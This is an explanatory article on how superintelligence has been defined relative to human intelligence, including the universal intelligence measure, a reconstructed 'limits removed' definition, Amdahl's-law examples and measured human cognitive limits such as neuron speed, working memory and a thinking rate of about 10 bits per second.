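# Superintelligence as Human Intelligence Without Its Limits, and the Boundary with Enhanced Humans

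## What superintelligence is measured against

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that thinks far better than humans do. Thinking here includes science, mathematics, planning, invention, persuasion and judgement about other people. Most of the literature concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), a computer system at that level. By contrast, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches a person across most cognitive tasks.

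One way to picture a superintelligence is as human thinking without its limits, which include slow neurons, a working memory that holds only a few items, a life of about eighty years, and narrow channels between minds, such as speech and writing. On this picture, superintelligence does not depend on computers, and a person whom drugs, genetic changes or implants had improved enough might also qualify. How much improvement is enough depends on the measure used. Writers have proposed several measures since the 1960s, and nearly all of them use human beings as the unit.

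### From the ultraintelligent machine to AI++

The earliest well-known definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) called a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This argument depends on the word "all", because a narrower definition might leave out machine design. Good did not expect an especially alien mind, since he thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He also thought the first such machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

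In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open what a superintelligence is made of (a digital computer, a network of computers, "cultured cortical tissue or what have you") and whether it has conscious experience. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

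Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, instead counts an intellect as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's introductory page, *What is "superintelligence"?*, uses this wording as its definition, and it serves as the default meaning of the word. Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, quotes another version, in which a superintelligence outperforms the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains", and adds that Bostrom himself concedes it is vague.

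In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to turn Good's reasoning into an explicit argument with premises, using three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human, he suggests, as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so his argument doesn't require settling whether the machine understands anything. He also stipulates that speed is separate from intelligence, so a mind that merely runs faster is not more intelligent in his sense. This fits poorly with accounts of superintelligence that begin by removing the limit of slow neurons.

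Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, also use a scale that grades performance one domain (one class of problems) at a time:

- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
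- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: nothing could do better.

On this scale, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "or optimal" because people can already play some games perfectly. In noughts and crosses, for example, correct play on both sides ends in a draw, so even a superintelligence could not beat a careful child.

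### Which tasks, which humans, what margin

These definitions have the same three parts, and most of the parts are specified with an adjective or adverb rather than a number.

| Definition | On which tasks | Against which humans | By what margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | all intellectual activities | any man, however clever | "far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | practically every field | the best human brains | "much" |
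| Bostrom, 2014 | virtually all domains of interest | humans | "greatly" |
| Chalmers, AI++ | intelligence, taken as one quantity | the most intelligent human | the gap between that human and a mouse |
| The five-step scale | every cognitive domain | all humans | "significant", or else optimal |

Chess is the standard example of why the tasks matter. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Bostrom and Yudkowsky recall that people had until then considered chess the epitome of intelligence. But Deep Blue could play only chess. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observe that if somebody changed the rules, Kasparov would remain a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had done significant work on it. Deep Blue's superiority was too narrow to meet the definitions, which require general superiority. For the same reason,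 *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), rules out the company's own AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

If a definition requires breadth, a system's weakest skills determine whether it qualifies. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, notes an odd consequence for the term "human-level". Because mental skills are diverse, a machine at least as good as a person at each of them would in practice be much better at many, and would look "very super-human" when it arrived. The phrase "virtually all" allows a few gaps, but nobody has fixed how many, or how to count domains. Mathematics, for example, could count as one domain or fifty. "Of interest" presumably means of interest to people, which brings human concerns into the definition a second time.

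The choice of which humans to compare against matters at least as much. Good and the earlier Bostrom use the most capable humans, while Bostrom's 2014 wording refers only to "humans". Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median person and ASI above large, well-coordinated groups of experts, which is a much higher bar than any single genius. They also point out that the human baseline moves, because people become more capable with better textbooks and technology. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues allow the human side only the technology and culture available in 2010. Any cutoff date would be arbitrary, but without one the baseline would keep changing.

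Only Chalmers uses more than an adverb to describe how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence. He compares the gap between the machine and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Ranking the three requires only an order, but claiming that the machine is *as far* beyond the person as the person is beyond the mouse requires a scale on which distances mean something. Chalmers acknowledges that he is assuming a suitable measure exists, and grants that someone might deny that intelligence is a single property or that anyone could measure it across systems.

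A superintelligence could far surpass humans and still be ignorant of many things. It could not, for example, count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly. Alignment researchers expect that its estimate would contain no error that a human could predict. If a person argued that the estimate was probably ten per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, the superintelligence would already have considered that.

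### Why an enhanced human could qualify

Bostrom's definition could apply to a person, unlike Good's, which is about a machine, or Chalmers's, which is about artificial intelligence. Bostrom's word "intellect" does not restrict what the mind is made of or how it originated, so a human with enough technological augmentation could be superintelligent, as a footnote on AISafety.info's page points out. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, treats improving the human brain and building thinking machines as different paths to greater intelligence. On the biological side, he lists education, infant nutrition, sleep, drugs for memory and concentration, genetic selection and genetic engineering, along with external aids from notepads to spreadsheets. His definition excludes neither path, though he expected machines to go further in the long run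 because they can run faster, may have better architectures and learning algorithms, and can be copied.

If an enhanced person can in principle satisfy the definition and an ordinary person does not, then some amount of enhancement marks the boundary, but "greatly" does not specify how much. The baseline is also unclear, because an enhanced human is presumably still a human. Read literally, Good's "any man however clever" would then include the cleverest enhanced man, and his ultraintelligent machine would have to outdo that man too. Bostrom's "humans" has the opposite problem, because an enhanced person can exceed humans in general only if the comparison class excludes people like her. Anyone who applies the definition to people therefore has to mean *unenhanced* humans, although the definition does not say so, and then has to decide whether someone with a good education and a laptop is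 unenhanced.

### A measure with no humans in it

An IQ score gives a person's standing relative to a larger group, because testers rescale raw results to a bell curve with a mean of 100, so it cannot serve as an absolute scale of intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that such relative scoring would work badly for machines, because some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population would change with every advance in technology. They set out to build a measure that does not refer to any group, starting from an informal idea, distilled from the psychological literature, of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

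Their construction has two parts that take turns. An agent (anything that acts) sends an action, and an environment returns an observation together with a reward, a number that stands for how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins each round, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With some imagination almost any game, exam or problem fits the same mould. Legg and Hutter take all the environments whose workings a computer program could specify, and cap the total reward available in each at 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then a weighted sum over every such environment μ:

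Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A very short program can print a string of a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity, while a long random string needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

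The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and they can't all get an equal share of a finite total. If simpler environments get more weight, agents do better on average by following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

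The formula makes no reference to humans. An agent's score depends only on the rewards that agent would collect, so in principle one could place a fly, a person and a computer on a single scale without choosing which people count as the standard. The scale also sensibly gives little credit for narrow superiority. Deep Blue would collect high rewards in the chess environment, but that environment is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue would collect little anywhere else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to rewards after which observations gets a higher score. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, weights each by simplicity and by fit with what it has observed, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

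Nobody can calculate the score, because finding K for an environment means finding the shortest program that specifies it and ruling out every shorter candidate. Some of those candidates will run forever, and there is no general method for identifying which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this problem, known as the halting problem. AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody can build it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A practical test could only try an agent on a finite sample of environments and approximate the weights.

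Legg and Hutter do not regard this as a defect in a definition, and they compare it with randomness. A truly random infinite sequence has no significant regularity of any kind, and no finite set of tests can establish that a given sequence is random. If mathematicians instead defined "random" as "passes these particular tests", somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to have a clean definition and imperfect tests for it.

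That seems a fair defence of the measure as an account of intelligence. But the measure does not help much with *super*intelligence, because calling a system far above human requires knowing where humans fall on the scale, and nobody does. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that a person's score is not that high compared with those of some machine-learning algorithms.

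Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure loosely for this reason. They take from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with AGI somewhere along it and ASI significantly further on, and conclude that they do not need exact thresholds for their purposes. They also consider the objection that "all computable tasks" is too broad a set, and mention that one could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. The definition would then depend on humans again, because they would choose the tasks.

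### AI systems in October 2026

The abilities of AI systems in October 2026 are very uneven compared with those of humans. Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. Language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. The report's examples from 2026 include a proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Another example is the translation of a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. The report's sources for the mathematics are publications by OpenAI, which produced the results, and it describes work at this level as possible only with a great deal of money and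 computing power.

The same report finds clear practical weaknesses in continual learning (continuing to acquire knowledge and skills after training), in tasks that require keeping track of very long stretches of material, and in robust planning. People learn continually without trying. Models with these weaknesses are not superintelligent under any definition that demands superiority in virtually every domain, however well they do at mathematics.

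## Defining superintelligence by removing human limits

Bostrom defines superintelligence by its level of performance and does not say what would have to change in a human mind for it to reach that level. One possible answer is that the limits on human thinking would have to be removed. Several writers have supplied parts of this idea, but none seems to have stated it in full as a definition, so the version here is reconstructed from their work.

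### What holds human thinking back

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, set out to explain why human intelligence has the character it has. He picked out three limits that apply to every problem a person has to solve:

- Time: a person can learn only from what happens in one lifetime, which is less than a million hours, and often has to learn much faster than that. Somebody who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive to see them all.
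- Computation: each person has one brain with a fixed capacity, and cannot add more when a problem turns out to be hard.
- Communication: nobody can copy the contents of one brain directly into another.

These limits make one another worse. A slow thinker with unlimited time could finish a long calculation, so a small brain is a greater handicap when life is short. Several people could share the calculation, or a successor could continue it after the first thinker died, but only if they could pass on partial results, and people can pass on very little of what is in their heads. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be a bad outcome for a system that could transfer its data to another copy of itself.

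Machines need not share these limits. Developers can add computing power to a machine and train it on more material than a person could encounter in a lifetime. Griffiths estimates that a person would have to talk continuously for over 5,000 years to produce as many words as were used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Developers can also copy what one machine has learned into another. Griffiths concludes that such machines would have a different kind of intelligence from people because the two face different problems, but he does not argue that machine intelligence would be greater.

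Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that some possible minds lack some or all of the human brain's constraints, and that such minds could very likely learn, reason and solve problems much better than people can. The constraints he lists are the brain's number of cells, its energy supply, the speed of communication inside it, how often its cells can signal, its memory capacity, the reliability of its components, and its input/output bandwidth (how much information can enter or leave each second). His evidence is that ability varies among humans and between species, and that machines already match or exceed people at tasks such as calculation and game-playing. The variation is a decent reason to doubt that human ability is a ceiling. The machine examples are weaker support for *general* superiority, because each concerns one task.

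Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, approaches the same question from the machine's side. A digital mind, in his usage, is any mind that runs on a computer, whether programmers designed it or somebody produced it by copying a human brain into software (an "upload"). He sorts its possible advantages over people into four groups:

- Hardware: a digital mind could run faster or do more things at once. Over a year, a mind that is 10 per cent faster gains more than an extra month of thinking.
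- Self-improvement: it could rewrite its own algorithms, design new mental modules for particular kinds of information, and edit out boredom and fatigue.
- Co-operation: it could copy itself, share skills with other minds, and work with its copies without conflicts of interest.
- Freedom from human handicaps: it could avoid common errors of reasoning. For example, people who have to say how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer an easier question, which is how fast it has been growing so far.

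The last group is unlike anything in Griffiths's or Carlsmith's lists, because a person who answers the easier question may have plenty of time and memory to answer the harder one. The definition depends a good deal on whether a bad habit of thought counts as a limit.

### The definition in symbols

Suppose a mind has n limits, and write b = (b₁, …, bₙ) for how generous each one is. For instance, b₁ might be the number of years available, b₂ the number of operations the mind can perform each second, and b₃ the number of items it can hold in working memory. Let S(b) be the set of all methods for tackling a task that fit within those limits, and let u(s) be how well method s does. The best attainable performance is then

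V(b) = the maximum of u(s) over all s in S(b)

Loosening one or more of the limits changes b to b′. Every method that fitted within the old limits still fits within the new ones, so S(b) is a subset of S(b′), and therefore V(b′) ≥ V(b). For example, a student with two hours for an exam can do anything that a student with one hour can do.

So relaxing a limit cannot lower V, but it may not raise it either. V rises only if one of the newly available methods beats the best of the old ones. The limit was *binding* if V rises and *slack* if it does not. Working memory is a binding limit for someone multiplying two six-digit numbers in her head, and much less of one once she uses a pencil. Brain speed is a slack limit for an adult who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, because thinking faster would not improve her play.

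Testing limits one at a time can be misleading. Suppose a proof requires holding ten ideas in mind for an hour, and a mathematician can hold four ideas for ten minutes. Increasing only her capacity or only her stamina would not be enough, so neither limit would seem to matter, even though loosening both would get her the proof.

The rule that V cannot fall assumes that a mind can ignore an extra resource without losing anything, and that its surroundings stay the same. Sotala describes a case, based on the economist Robin Hanson's work, in which the surroundings change. If uploaded workers can copy themselves, the copies compete for jobs until a copy earns only what its hardware costs to run. Each worker has gained an option, but may end up worse off because all the others have gained it too. A more capable mind is therefore not necessarily a more successful one, but this is not a serious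 problem for a definition of intelligence, because u measures how well a mind does a task rather than how well its life goes.

In the reconstructed definition, h stands for the ordinary human settings and b for some more generous setting. A superintelligence is a mind that achieves, in virtually all domains of interest, what a human mind could attain at b, where b is generous enough that the result greatly exceeds ordinary human performance. The definition requires b to be more generous than h, but it still relies on the word "greatly" to indicate how much more.

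### A project with one slow step

Suppose a research project takes one person 1,000 hours of reading, 1,000 hours of thinking and 500 hours of laboratory work, one after the other. If she could read and think 100 times faster, those two stages would take 10 hours each, but the laboratory work would still take 500. The total would fall from 2,500 hours to 520, so she would finish the project only about 4.8 times faster.

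The general formula is Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes for computer programs that can run only partly in parallel. If a fraction f of the work becomes n times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. Here f is 0.8 and n is 100. Even if n were infinite, the whole would become only 5 times faster, because 500 hours of laboratory work would remain. Genewein and colleagues include this among the limits that would apply even to an ASI, because an experiment on living things, economies or the weather can go only as fast as the system it studies, unless somebody can simulate that system precisely enough.

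| Change | Reading | Thinking | Laboratory | Total hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Laboratory work 2 times faster | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 2,250 | 1.1 |
| Reading and thinking 100 times faster | 10 | 10 | 500 | 520 | 4.8 |
| Both changes | 10 | 10 | 250 | 270 | 9.3 |
| Reading and thinking 100 times faster, with more thinking to save experiments | 10 | 60 | 300 | 370 | 6.8 |

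How much one limit matters depends on the others. A laboratory that works twice as fast saves the ordinary researcher a tenth of the time, but it saves the accelerated researcher nearly half.

The last row shows why V is a maximum over methods. Suppose 5,000 extra hours of thought would let the researcher design better experiments and save 200 hours in the laboratory. This would not be worthwhile for an ordinary person, but the accelerated researcher does the extra thinking in 50 hours, so she saves 150 hours overall. The figure of 4.8 therefore applies only if she keeps working as she did before, and the gain is larger if she can replace experiments with thought.

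Instead of finishing early, she could take on a more ambitious project. Sotala notes that people often use a computer's additional processors to solve a larger problem in the same time. In 2,500 hours, the accelerated researcher could do the same 500 hours of laboratory work and the equivalent of 200,000 human hours of reading and thinking, compared with 2,000 for an ordinary person. She is about 5 times better when measured by time to completion and 100 times better when measured by depth of thought, and the definition does not specify which measure of "performance" to use.

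### What a mind can attain and what it achieves

V(b) is the best that any method could do within limits b. A particular mind may do worse, because it doesn't know the best method or doesn't use it. Sotala cites a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. The better algorithms would have helped on the 1988 machines too, so those machines could have done much better than they did without any change to their hardware.

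Researchers in AI call an agent *boundedly optimal* if it runs the program that does best on the machine it has. In the notation above, a boundedly optimal agent achieves V(b). *Resource rationality* is the related idea in psychology that much of human thinking makes sense as the best use of limited resources. Griffiths gives the formal version, known as rational metareasoning. A classically rational agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility. A rational metareasoner first has to pick a computation c (a piece of thinking to do), and picks the one that maximises

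max over a of E[u(x)] − cost(c)

where the expectation E uses the probabilities of the outcomes x that the computation c has led the agent to estimate. Thinking is worth doing only as long as the improvement in the decision is greater than the cost of the thinking. For example, suppose that an hour spent comparing insurance policies would save someone £15, and she values an hour of her time at £20. She should pick a policy by a quick rule and accept that she will sometimes pick badly. If she thought 100 times faster, the same comparison would cost her 20p, and the quick rule would be a mistake.

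Griffiths uses this to explain why psychologists, who see people make elementary errors, have a lower opinion of human reasoning than computer scientists, who have tried to build something that can handle the same range of problems. He attributes both the errors and the versatility to people making good use of limited computation.

If he is right that people use their brains efficiently, then human achievement is fairly close to V(h), and large improvements will require looser limits. Otherwise, people could improve by learning better methods. The evidence is mixed. Sotala cites a finding by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to some biases, including overconfidence, which suggests that limited computation causes at least part of the problem. But he also describes a theory that people evolved to hold socially useful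 beliefs, whether or not they are true, and to produce reasonable-sounding justifications for them afterwards. More computation would not obviously cure that, because a faster mind with the same motives might just produce better justifications.

### Three test cases

A definition of superintelligence as human intelligence without its limits has to keep the whole range of human abilities and loosen the limits on them. A pocket calculator is free of the limits that make arithmetic hard for people, since it is fast and does not get tired or lose its place. This doesn't bring it closer to superintelligence, because it lacks the human abilities that looser limits are supposed to extend.

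Imagine a woman who remembers every page she has ever read but is poor at abstraction, meaning she struggles to see what different cases have in common. As a lawyer, she would beat almost anyone at recalling precedents but might be worse than average at finding the principle that unites them. Her memory far exceeds the normal human limit, but her poor abstraction holds her back in the second task. The *best attainable* performance with a memory like hers is at least as good as with an ordinary one, since a method could leave out the surplus detail, but she doesn't have that method. She is therefore not superintelligent, and her case also shows that a person's achievement can fall short in a task even when V has not fallen.

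The third case is a mind with no human ancestry. Sotala notes that programmers might build an AGI from the principles of computer science, with little or no resemblance to the human psyche. If the definition required starting with an actual human mind and removing its limits, this AGI could never qualify, however capable it was. That would contradict Bostrom's view that an intellect can be made of anything. The human mind with looser limits works better as a standard of comparison, so that another mind qualifies if it performs at least as well, whatever its history. AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, would then qualify even though it isn't based on human psychology. But on this reading, removing limits describes a level of performance and no longer explains how every superintelligence would reach it.

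### Whether removing limits is necessary or sufficient

A superintelligence may not have to be free of every human limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, suggest keeping an AGI at or below human level by giving it human limits, such as caps on its operations per second and working memory. They conclude that limiting hardware would not be enough, because a machine that ran no faster than a person might still be what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly better at thinking. They also recommend giving the machine much less storage than a brain has, because it might organise its memory more efficiently.

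If they are right, a mind could become superintelligent within human limits of speed and memory by using better methods. Whether this is possible depends on how far V(h) exceeds what people actually achieve, which nobody knows.

Defining superintelligence as human intelligence without its limits is informative only if the definition lists those limits in advance, as Griffiths and Carlsmith do. Whether loosening the listed limits would be enough to produce a superintelligence is then a factual question. One could count poor methods as another limit, so that a mind with better methods has also had a limit removed. But if "limit" covers everything that separates a person from a superintelligence, the definition is trivially true.

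More computing power or time would not be enough for every mind. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails on nearly all problems of realistic size, including chess, even with more computing power. The strongest chess programs examine only a small part of the possible continuations, so they depend on selecting the promising ones. In general, a learner needs inductive biases, meaning anything other than the data that influences its conclusions. Good inductive biases make a search manageable, but a system whose biases rule out the right answer will not find it with any amount of extra computing power. Motivation could also be an obstacle, since a person with 10,000 years to work on a problem might get bored after five.

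The case for sufficiency is stronger if the starting mind already has general human-level ability. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this would not amount to ASI, even though no member of the group would be cleverer than a human. They leave open which kinds of tasks such groups could do well and how to organise them. Sotala's remarks about uploads suggest that the question of organisation is serious, because copies of a person might co-operate no better than people do now.

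### The objection that limits produce abilities

The definition treats limits as obstacles to abilities that a mind would have anyway. But some human abilities may exist *because* of the limits, so removing the limits might remove those abilities too.

Griffiths is the main source of this objection, although he does not present it as one. He argues that people break problems into subgoals because they lack the computing power to plan to the end. Mathematicians have used computers to show that any Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn, and Griffiths describes them as entries in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate stages, such as completing one side, using a method that fits in a booklet.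 Similarly, Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they could not see what goal the moves served. Griffiths thinks there may have been no such goal, only a small expected advantage many moves later.

He traces other abilities to the remaining limits. People learn from few examples because their lives are short. They teach because a learner with limited time needs the best possible examples. Language brings people closer to copying information between brains. Machines that can copy their knowledge directly might not need teaching or language.

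Lawrence makes a similar argument about communication. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) defines an intelligence's *embodiment factor* as its computing power divided by its communication bandwidth. He puts this at about 10 for a desktop computer and about 10¹⁶ for a person. The human figure is very rough, since it uses the computing power needed to simulate a brain as a stand-in for what the brain does. In the notes to a talk, *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, he says a computer would need a couple of minutes to communicate everything it computes in one second, while a person would need 15 billion years. His estimates of human bandwidth vary. *The Atomic Human* (Lawrence, 2025) uses about 2,000 bits a minute, a third of the rounded figure behind his original ratio, but a factor of three doesn't affect an argument about a ratio this large.

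Lawrence argues that because people can share so little of what they think, each has to maintain a private model of the world and the people in it, and put a lot of intelligence into choosing what to say. One of his examples is a scene that the screenwriter Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows her mother has died. They have exchanged almost no information, but it is enough because each has a detailed model of the other. In Genewein and colleagues' summary of his later work, this communication bottleneck also forces people to form a hierarchy of abstractions, which a machine with high bandwidth might never need to form.

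Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, extend the argument to the brain's cells. A single neuron can represent very little, so they argue that the brain must compress what it receives and keep mainly the structure. They cite recordings of neurons that respond to a pattern such as ABAB whatever A and B are. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but the rules stay the same. Somebody who has learned the rules can tackle a taller tower without starting again. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with language models, which they say match patterns without understanding concepts. That contrast is much less convincing given the original mathematics that AI systems had produced by 2026.

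One reply is that, by the definition of V, a mind with looser limits can still use the old methods. Somebody who acquires a complete table of cube solutions can keep the booklet, and a mind with high bandwidth can choose to send short messages. Cohen and colleagues themselves recommend that engineers build constraints into AI systems to get the benefits, which suggests that a useful bottleneck doesn't require a general shortage of resources.

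Another reply is that some of these abilities only compensate for the limits, so a mind without the limits would not miss them. This is right about the cube if the aim is to solve it in as few moves as possible, since 20 moves is better than 50, but it doesn't hold for abstraction in general. The habit of breaking a problem into parts helps with new puzzles, for which a table of solutions to an old one is useless. Any mind that someone could actually build would also have some limit on its computing power, and would keep meeting problems too large for a table. It would still have good reason to form abstractions, as chess programs have good reason to search selectively.

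Limits also probably do not produce abilities by themselves. Griffiths says that all vertebrates share the three limits. Trout have short lives, small brains and very limited communication, but they have not developed language, formal education or mathematics. Limits may explain why these abilities are useful to a creature that can develop them, but something else has to explain why humans could develop them.

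These replies defend the claim about V, which concerns what is attainable, but they do not show that a mind growing up without the limits would in fact learn to abstract. Genewein and colleagues think that training on human writing has given AI systems some grasp of human abstractions, but they are unsure whether this is enough. They ask what a modern language model could do if all its training text came from before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since human physicists with the same starting point needed more than two centuries and many experiments.

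The objection therefore has more force against some routes to superintelligence than others. An adult whose brain is sped up has already learned to abstract, plan and explain, and has no obvious reason to lose these abilities. An AI system not trained on human work would have to acquire them some other way. A child enhanced from birth is somewhere in between, because she would inherit whatever evolution has built into human brains but learn under looser limits. Griffiths notes that exploring is worthwhile for longer when there is more life left to use what one learns, so a child who could expect to live for a thousand years might sensibly put off settling into adult habits of thought for a very long time.

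## The limits on human thinking and their measured size

To say how far a mind exceeds the ordinary human settings, written h above, we need to know those settings. Researchers have measured some directly, such as how fast neurons fire and how many digits people can repeat. Other figures, such as the amount a person can learn in a lifetime, combine a measurement with assumptions.

Estimates of the brain's total computing power are little better than guesses. Sotala collects estimates of what it would take to run a mind on a computer, and they range from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations a second. Part of the spread is because the highest figures are for copying a particular brain, while the lowest are for any program that does the same job. The estimates are still too far apart to show whether a given supercomputer has more raw power than a brain.

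### Neurons and nerve fibres

Most neurons in the brain communicate by brief electrical pulses, or spikes. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book, puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 spikes a second and a microprocessor's speed at about 2 billion cycles a second. Neurons usually fire well below their peak. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) notes that they average only a few spikes a second in the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer.

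A neuron's spike and a processor's cycle do different amounts of work, so the difference in their rates does not mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person. Slow neurons do limit how many steps a brain can take one after another. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred such steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. Recognising a friend's face takes less than a second, so a huge number of neurons must be working on it at once. Working in parallel helps much less with a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

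Signals also travel slowly in the brain. They move along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, compared with 300 million metres a second for light between electronic processors. If a signal has to go from one part of a brain to another and back within 10 milliseconds, the two parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart. A human head is much smaller than that, so at this delay the limit matters more for how large a brain could become than for the brains people have. An electronic system with the same delay could be the size of a dwarf planet.

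Practice cannot close gaps this large, but it can reduce the number of steps a task needs. For example, a fluent reader recognises whole words and no longer has to spell them out.

Bostrom argues that neurons are less reliable than transistors, so the brain has to use several to do the work of one reliable component. Zheng and Meister find this implausible, because a single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond, and a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as precisely as the whole monkey can. They also see little sign that the brain keeps spare copies of its neurons, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can abolish vision in part of the visual field. If they are right, replacing neurons with more reliable parts would gain less than Bostrom expected.

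### Working memory

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and use at one moment. The classic estimate, made by the psychologist George Miller and repeated in *Artificial Stupidity*, is seven items, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan later estimated about four, and Bostrom uses four or five. These numbers count *chunks*, or units the person already knows. The digits 1, 9, 4, 5 are four chunks to someone who hears them separately, but one to someone who hears the year the Second World War ended. Miller's figure is higher partly because people group items when they can.

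The psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson showed how much chunks can help by training a student to repeat random digits in order. After long practice, he could repeat about 80. He was a keen runner, so he turned short groups of digits into race times, then arranged those groups into larger ones. He had no such system for letters, and when the experimenters tested him on them, his span was ordinary again, which showed that he had found a much better method for digits but had not enlarged his working memory.

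Memory champions do something similar. One memorised the order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds. Champions typically imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving each item at a point along the route, which lets them use their memory for places to store other kinds of information.

People can also pursue only one demanding train of thought at a time. In laboratory tests, people who have to respond to two signals in quick succession delay the second response until they have dealt with the first. Zheng and Meister give the example of chess grandmasters, who consider possible moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would give them a great advantage. Even a lifetime of training does not seem to have removed this limit for them.

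Machines can have much larger working memories than humans, and Genewein and colleagues add that machines can also read and write to memory much faster. Bostrom warns against directly comparing the four chunks of human working memory with a computer's memory in bytes, because one chunk can stand for a lot of information. A system with a large memory also may not be able to use it all well, and current language models still have trouble with very long material.

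### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister also reviewed measurements spanning most of a century and estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Meister told The Transmitter that one can think of the rate as the number of binary decisions a person makes in a second.

Typing shows how they compute it. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. If each of the 26 letters were equally likely, every keystroke would carry 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess much of what comes next, and the true figure is only about 1 bit per character. So the rate is

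2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text.

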